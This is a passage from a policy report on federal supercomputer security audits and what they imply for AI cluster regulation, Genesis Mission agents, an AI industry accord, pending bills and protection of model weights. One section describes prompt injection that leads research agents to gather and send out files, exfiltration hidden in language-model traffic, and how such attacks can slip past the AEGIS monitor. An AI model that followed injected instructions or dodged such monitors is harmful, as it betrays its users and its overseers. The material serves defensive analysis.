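Audits could in principle show whether the laboratories' approach works. *The Department of Energy's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (DOE Office of Inspector General, 2025) covers 29 of the department's locations for fiscal year 2024, including some under NNSA and the department's science offices. The department had closed 19 of 63 earlier recommendations, or 30 percent, compared with 62 percent in the previous year's evaluation. The inspector general issued 79 new recommendations, and the department closed three of them, leaving 120 open in total at the end of the year.

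Problems with identity and access led to 21 of the new recommendations. Many of these problems were basic, and sites could fix them without a zero-trust architecture. One site had nine multifunction devices and a remote access controller with default credentials, which allowed connections without authentication. Another did not promptly remove people's access to an application after they left. Four sites had trouble controlling privileged accounts, and at one of them three developers could change production software without prior approval.

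In one case relevant to how the department relaxes its rules, an application could not support all the required password settings. Staff told the inspectors that the authorizing official knew, but the site could not show that anyone had formally accepted the risk. If this happened with a supercomputer, an outsider could not tell an approved exception from a rule the laboratory had failed to follow.

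The accounting firm KPMG also rated six unnamed sites for the inspector general on a five-level scale, separate from CISA's four stages. OMB considers level 4 or above effective.

| What KPMG assessed | Ratings at sites A to F | Sites at level 4 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant login for ordinary users | 2, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 |
| Phishing-resistant login for privileged users | 4, 2, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 5 |
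| Control of privileged accounts | 2, 2, 3, 1, 3, 3 | 0 |
| Endpoint detection and other defenses against data theft | 1, 2, 3, 1, 3, 3 | 0 |
| Ongoing assessment and authorization of systems | 3, 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 | 0 |

The first row looks surprisingly good, since the department's main computing centers still tell their users to log in with one-time codes. The six sites may not include those centers, or the ratings may mostly reflect office systems. Either way, we can't infer much about a supercomputer from its site's good rating.

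The public report never mentions supercomputers. Inspectors may have tested a login node among the servers they scanned, but they left out the names of locations and systems for security reasons. They also chose systems by judgment, not at random, and warned that the weaknesses they found might not be representative of the whole department. So the report, including its 120 open recommendations, is not evidence that the supercomputers are either secure or insecure.

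Even an inspector who did examine a supercomputer might miss its particular weaknesses. Participants at the 2023 workshop said that most vulnerability researchers are unfamiliar with HPC, and the draft overlay recommends assessors who know these systems. Assessors would also need to know which rules the laboratory was using. At four of the six sites that KPMG rated, 82 of 101 systems were still on the fourth revision of NIST's control catalog, which NIST had withdrawn in September 2021. The HPC overlay adapts the fifth revision, so operators of a supercomputer still on the fourth would have to update its basic controls before they could properly claim to follow the overlay.

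The next year's results are less detailed. *Weaknesses Identified With the Department of Energy's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (DOE Office of Inspector General, 2026) reports 33 findings for fiscal year 2025, 13 of them repeated from earlier years, and makes 73 recommendations. KPMG found access-control problems in several financial systems, which it classified as a "significant deficiency". Managers at two locations rejected nine of the recommendations. In the public part of the letter, the inspector general did not disclose whether any of this involved a supercomputer and withheld the status of individual findings.

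Two other reviews examined the department's overall security management. MeriTalk reported in December 2025 that the inspector general had found no department-wide framework for governing AI and cybersecurity. KPMG then audited the department's governance of cybersecurity and information technology. The public summary, DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy’s Cybersecurity and Information Technology Governance Program* (2026), reports that KPMG made 11 recommendations and that the department agreed with all of them. The problems included outdated contracts, which is consistent with how long Order 205.1D took to reach Berkeley Lab and PNNL. KPMG also found that the department had not finished a comprehensive inventory of its information systems. Without one, the department would struggle to say how many of its supercomputers follow the overlay and how many operate under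 exceptions.

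## What the laboratory precedent offers regulators of AI computing

The Energy Department is connecting its supercomputers to commercial AI systems, which brings AI companies into contact with the federal rules on supercomputer security. Six AI companies have also promised to adopt internal standards for safety controls by January 31, 2027, and members of Congress have proposed binding rules. The laboratories' experience could help whoever writes these standards or rules, because AI developers train their models on clusters of much the same design. But supercomputers receive several of their exceptions for reasons that don't apply to AI companies.

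### The Genesis Mission

On November 24, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), which directs the Energy Department to build an "American Science and Security Platform" for AI research. The platform is to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers with cloud computing, scientific datasets and AI models. It is also to run AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and carry out a series of steps, such as choosing the next simulation and submitting it to the scheduler.

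The energy secretary had until February 22, 2026 to identify the computers available for the platform, including those of industry partners, and until August 21, 2026 to try to demonstrate the platform on at least one scientific problem.

The order contains no technical security rules, but it requires the secretary to run the platform in line with applicable federal cybersecurity standards. These presumably include M-22-09, although the order does not mention zero trust. The order is stricter about non-federal collaborators who use the platform's data, models and computers. The secretary must set "uniform and stringent" cybersecurity standards for them and must vet users to the highest standards.

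Uniform standards would change practice at the laboratories, where computing centers now handle logins differently and authorizing officials decide on exceptions site by site. A job that started at Oak Ridge, read data stored at Argonne and finished in a company's cloud would run under two site plans and the company's own policy, and the order does not specify who accepts the risk for the whole job. The secretary must report on the platform to the president every year, but the required topics, such as user engagement, partnerships and research results, do not include security incidents or exceptions.

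### A contractor's criticism

The most detailed published criticism appears to come from Ian Lee, director of advanced computing solutions at ShorePoint, a federal IT security firm. Lee, in *The Genesis Mission has a security problem*, argues that nobody designed the laboratories' security for this much connection to outside systems. He supports the mission itself but sees four problems:

- **Identity:** A single job may use a laboratory supercomputer, a commercial cloud and a shared data store. Lee calls managing identity and access across such boundaries "almost entirely unsolved" in federal HPC.
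- **Software:** AI researchers rely heavily on open-source tools and on containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run. A tampered container could execute on a sensitive federal machine.
- **Users:** The mission will bring in more people, and HPC centers lack the data and the analysts to notice when one of them behaves strangely.
- **Standards:** NIST's control catalog is a good foundation, but the guidance on applying it has not caught up with AI training on the largest machines.

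Lee describes no break-in and gives no measurements. He recommends new security assessments designed for HPC and more spending on behavioral monitoring, work that a firm like his could sell. He also overstates how closed federal supercomputers used to be, writing that they were isolated by default and served a small group of vetted researchers. That description fits the weapons laboratories much better than an open-science machine such as Frontier.

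His point about identity is stronger than it first looks, because federated login solves only part of the problem. NERSC already accepts some logins from other institutions, but these only get a researcher into the machine. They do not determine which files her job may read after it moves to another site, or who can stop the job there.

The HPC overlay addresses part of Lee's complaint about standards, though he does not mention it. Guo and colleagues wrote it for machines that train AI models as well as those that run simulations, and NIST lists protecting AI models among the overlay's purposes. However, the overlay adapts controls for a single HPC system with a boundary around it. The Genesis platform joins several such systems to company-owned clouds, and the riskiest connections are the ones between them.

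In its comments on the order, LawAI raised a different issue, the oversight of research that has both beneficial and dangerous uses, for example in biotechnology, as AI and automated laboratories speed it up. LawAI is a research institute and does not sell security services.

### When a legitimate agent is the intruder

The platform's AI agents create a problem that better logins cannot solve. File permissions, the scheduler and Lincoln Laboratory's user-based firewall all apply rules based on who owns a program. An agent that belongs to an honest researcher and uses her valid credentials can still carry out an attacker's instructions.

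Jie Li of Texas Tech University and three colleagues, one of them at the chipmaker Nvidia, call this a "hijacked authorized agent" in *Attestation is All You Need*. The usual method is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. For example, the oceanographer's agent might open a shared data file whose header contains an instruction to collect files from her other projects and send them out. The agent may not be able to tell that the instruction didn't come from her.

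Agents also have a convenient way to get data out. Many regularly send encrypted requests to a language model on a company's servers, and the supercomputer center has to allow that traffic. Stolen data in one of these requests would look like ordinary work, though the attacker would still need a way to collect it at the other end.

The team's proposed defense, AEGIS, checks what an agent does as well as who owns it:

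1. Before the job starts, someone writes a profile of what the agent may do: which files it may open, which outside addresses it may contact, which tools it may run and how much data it may send. A template or a language model can also produce the profile.
2. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the job's number in the scheduler, so an attacker can't substitute a looser one.
3. On each compute node, a monitor in the operating system's kernel records the agent's system calls.
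4. Once a second, the node sends a signed summary to a central verifier, which compares it with the profile.
5. The verifier also compares agents with one another. If one agent writes a file and another reads it shortly afterward, the verifier raises an alert.
6. Depending on how serious the violation is, AEGIS slows the job, cuts off its access to shared storage, pauses it, or ends it and revokes the agent's credentials.

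This comes close to the continual evaluation of sessions that OMB proposed in 2022. It is also a partial answer to what a center should do with a suspicious job. Pausing the job stops a possible theft without destroying days of work, although the job's nodes would sit idle until someone investigated.

The team tested AEGIS with four attacks on a single 256-core node, running each attack three times. AEGIS caught every one.

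| Attack | How it works | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|
| Shared file system | Instructions hidden in a data file | Forbidden files and an unapproved outside address |
| Shared node | Instructions left in a temporary directory by another user's job | Network rules |
| Tampered tool | Instructions hidden in the output of a tool that the agent runs | Access to sensitive files, and rules on outgoing data |
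| Cooperating agents | One agent leaves data in a shared place and another sends them out | Forbidden files, and the comparison between agents |

Detection took about half a second, partly because the team launched the attacks halfway through the one-second interval between checks. An attack that began just after a check could run for almost a full second. At most 519 bytes left the machine before detection, but the test attacks carried very little data, so this figure doesn't show how much a determined thief could take.

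The comparison with other defenses used simulated activity. Three conventional methods (inspecting outgoing traffic, auditing file use and confining the agent to a restricted environment) each caught two of the four attacks. Software that looked for unusual behavior by one agent at a time caught none. AEGIS caught all four when an optional feature that searches for known injection phrases was on. With that feature off, as it is by default, AEGIS missed the tampered tool. The team designed both the attacks and the versions of the competing defenses, so a test by outsiders might show a smaller gap.

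AEGIS raised no false alarms in 42 harmless actions, which is encouraging, but 42 actions are too few to establish its false-alarm rate. A system with a true rate of 7 percent would still have about a 5 percent chance of raising none in 42 independent actions. At a 7 percent rate, an agent that took 1,000 harmless actions overnight would set off about 70 false alarms, and researchers would soon ask the center to turn the system off.

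The team acknowledges other limits. AEGIS can block only what an agent's profile forbids. If the oceanographer's profile lets her agent read a project's data and send 10 megabytes a day to a language model, a hijacked agent could leak 10 megabytes of that project every day without violating the profile. AEGIS also relies on each node's kernel, so an intruder with root access could defeat it. The team has not shown that one central verifier can keep up with thousands of real nodes, since the figures for larger numbers of agents come from controlled simulations.

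AEGIS is therefore a promising prototype, but not yet a control that a regulator could require. The profile, a written list of what each agent may do, may be the most useful part, because a center could ask for one before it could check every system call.

### What AI companies have promised

AI developers have no equivalent of the Energy Department's order. In September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At the launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

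The accord originally had no dates. In December, the White House published a schedule for the six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the commitments:

- By December 31, 2026, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls.
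- By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place.
- By the same January date, it is to aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

The list does not mention computing clusters or the protection of models from theft. A company could count both as technical safety controls, but it could also write standards that cover only how its models behave. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

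Auditors have already complained that the accord tells them too little. Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, a seller of AI assurance services, sees a large loophole in the accord's independent assessments and asks who will audit the auditors (*Schellman CEO*, 2026). Another professional auditor calls for rules to keep careful firms from losing business to careless ones (*I audit tech companies for a living*, Federal News Network, 2026). Both would benefit from rules that favored established firms, but the Energy Department's experience supports their concern. KPMG had a federal control catalog to audit against and still found sites using a version that NIST had withdrawn. An auditor who arrives at an AI company in January may have only the company's own standards to audit against.

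### What the bills cover

Three bills would replace these promises with law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them as of December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who checks the company | When a check or approval comes | Closest link to computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft; Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the company | Before the company uses a model internally or releases it | The government could limit "inputs to the development of frontier models" |
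| MONITOR Act (Senator Schiff) | Independent verification organizations | Before release | None in the comparison |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Trahan's revised version) | Independent verification organizations | Not specified in the comparison; no binding federal safety standards | A proposal to add rules on containing models |

The comparison by Hashim and colleagues does not mention cluster security under any of the three bills, though the bills' full texts may address it. The SAFE AI Act comes nearest to the subject. Computing power is one of the main inputs to an AI model, so a regulator enforcing a limit on inputs might need to know how much computing a company had used. It would then need records from the cluster that the company could not easily falsify. Logging in the management zone, which runs the scheduler, would therefore matter for enforcing the limit as well as for guarding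 against theft.

The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act published their outline only on November 19, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start. An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act, from July, called for published descriptions of models, risk-management frameworks, audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance (*Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

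Representative Suhas Subramanyam made the containment proposal after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kelley (2026) reported the proposal in August in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. Containing a model means keeping it out of systems it should not reach. In practice, this would require many of the internal barriers that supercomputers lack, so a containment rule could affect cluster design even if it did not mention clusters.

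Another bill addresses theft by distillation, in which someone asks a model large numbers of questions and trains a cheaper model on the answers. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a plan to have NIST write guidance against distillation. The attacker uses the service that the company sells to the public, so they never have to enter the cluster.

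A broader proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would have NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and several other agencies define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires, much as the department already sorts nuclear facilities by hazard. Independent examiners would work inside AI companies.

### Four practices that might transfer

Nobody appears to have tested the federal supercomputer rules on a private AI cluster, so the claims below are inferences from how the machines and rules work, except those with a named source.

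**Tailoring by zone** should also work well for AI developers' clusters, which have the same four zones. Small interruptions on compute nodes can slow a training run just as they slow an ocean model. Separate rules let a developer use ordinary security tools on the login and management servers without installing them on thousands of compute nodes.

Regulators could also have operators help write the standard, as laboratory staff did with the overlay. An AI company's engineers would know which controls would stall a training run. But the companies compete with one another and have more to gain from weak rules than a laboratory does. Laboratory staff could check the companies' input. They run machines of similar size, can tell when a company exaggerates how much a control would slow its machines, and don't sell AI models.

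It would help the accord's auditors if companies recorded their compensating controls. Suppose a company leaves the traffic between its nodes unencrypted. An auditor could not learn this from a statement that the company meets its internal standard. With a record of the missing control, the substitute and the reason, the auditor could test whether the substitute worked. Companies could also publish a yearly count of their exceptions by type of control, which the Energy Department's order does not require.

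Having a named person accept the risk is the hardest practice to copy. An AI company has no federal authorizing official. The nearest equivalent would be an executive, who would weigh the company's costs against harm that might fall mostly on other people. The accord's independent board committee could review the decision, but its members would still owe their duties to the company.

A laboratory also needs authorization before its supercomputer starts running. Under the MONITOR Act, by contrast, a company would need approval before it released a model, which might by then have been on the cluster for months and could have been stolen at any point. Even the SAFE AI Act's tests before internal use would come after much of the training was over. A regulator who wanted to prevent theft would have to approve the cluster's security before a large training run began.

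### Owners, users and weights

The Energy Department can set security terms for a laboratory's supercomputer through its purchases and contracts, but it cannot do the same for a cluster that an AI developer built with its own money. Congress could give the government that power by law, or agencies could make security a condition of buying a company's AI services.

The Genesis Mission offers a narrower but quicker route, because the order already directs the energy secretary to set standards for outside collaborators. Without waiting for Congress, he could require companies on the platform to follow the HPC overlay. The requirement would cover the machines they contribute and the access they receive, but probably not the separate clusters where they train their own products.

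An AI developer's users are also easier to control. Unlike the outside researchers on an open-science supercomputer, the people who log in to a developer's training cluster mostly work for the developer. Several of the overlay's allowances, as they stood in the 2025 draft, therefore lose some or all of their justification:

| Allowance in the draft overlay | Reason at a laboratory | Does it hold for an AI developer? |
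|---|---|---|
| Other forms of multi-factor login for outside users | Many have no federal card | Mostly no; the company can give each employee a security key |
| Little control over the computers from which people log in | The laboratory doesn't own them | No; the company can require its own managed laptops |
| Programs that nobody has approved | Researchers write new code every day | Partly; its researchers do too, but the company can make them submit code through a system that records who wrote and reviewed it |
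| No repeated login | Interruptions disrupt long sessions | Partly; the company could make an exception for people who can copy finished models |
| A private network instead of encryption between nodes | Encryption slows the job | Yes, until hardware makes encryption cheap enough |
| Fewest log details from the storage and computing zones | The volume would be too great | Partly; the company could still log every attempt to open the files that hold a model |

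The case is less clear for developers who rent their computers, because a cloud company with several customers has to separate strangers from one another, just as a laboratory does.

Laboratories and AI developers differ most in what a thief would want from them. A laboratory holds thousands of projects, and few outsiders would want most of them. An AI developer's most valuable asset is its model weights, the numbers that a model learns during training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on other computers, without the developer's safeguards and without paying for the training. Unlike a stolen password, which the developer can change, stolen weights can't be taken back. The US government has begun to treat weights as sensitive goods in their own right. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) describes the Commerce Department's demand in June for export licenses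 on two of Anthropic's models as the first direct use of export controls on weights.

During training, the weights are in the memory of the compute nodes, and the cluster regularly saves copies to storage. The draft overlay ranks the compute and storage zones last for detailed logging, behind the management zone. An AI developer has good reason to protect the management zone too, but an employee with ordinary rights to the storage system might copy the weights without using that zone. A developer that followed the draft's priorities could therefore have poor records of the theft, even if it had excellent records of what its administrators did.

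The size of the weights gives the developer one advantage. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. How long it takes to copy depends on the speed of the connection to the outside:

1. Two terabytes is 16 trillion bits.
2. At 100 Gb/s, a common speed for a large research connection, a thief needs 160 seconds.
3. If the company limits outgoing traffic from the cluster to 10 Mb/s, the same copy takes about 18.5 days.

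A monitor that stopped a 100 Gb/s transfer after half a second would let about 6 gigabytes out, or 0.3 percent of the model. Speed limits and monitoring look more attractive for an AI developer than for a laboratory, where astronomers and climate scientists need to move huge files in and out every day. The overlay's advice to inspect only a copy of incoming traffic suits those scientists. A developer has more reason to inspect and slow outgoing traffic, and it can create a separate, closely monitored path for the occasional transfer of a finished model to the machines that serve customers.

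### Whether to copy the overlay

The best argument for copying the overlay is the short deadline. NIST took a year to turn its draft into a final version, and the six companies have about eight weeks until their deadline in January. They could hardly write something as thorough in that time, but they could adopt the overlay and record where they depart from it. Auditors could then test against a public standard and compare the companies control by control. The overlay's rules on separating administrators from other users and clearing processors between customers would make sense on almost any AI cluster. The approach also has a precedent outside the federal government, since Isambard-AI followed NIST's earlier guide to the four zones.

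The argument against copying the overlay is that lawmakers would turn a laboratory's compromises into a national minimum. The overlay starts from NIST's moderate baseline, but sponsors of the AI bills are worried about catastrophic harm, so the high baseline would be a more natural starting point. HPC operators disagree about whether an enclave with few internal checks is good security. A company that met the legal standard could tell customers, courts and inspectors that such an enclave complied with federal rules.

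The allowances are also safer in their original setting. A laboratory may leave its internal traffic unencrypted, but an authorizing official can still refuse to accept that for a particular machine. If Congress adopted the same allowance without giving anyone the power to refuse, every company could leave its internal traffic unencrypted without having to justify it.

Changes in hardware could make the problem worse over time. The draft predicted that encryption between nodes would become more practical. A voluntary guide can change when that happens, but laws and executive policies tend to last longer. M-22-09, for example, appears to still be in effect more than two years after its deadline.

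On balance, regulators have good reason to copy the overlay's structure, but little reason to adopt all of its allowances. A company could divide its cluster into the same four zones and start from the same list of controls, but claim an allowance only after showing that the reason for it applies to its own machine. Each allowance based on speed could expire when the company bought its next generation of processors, and the company would then have to measure how much encryption slows the new hardware before leaving the traffic unencrypted again.
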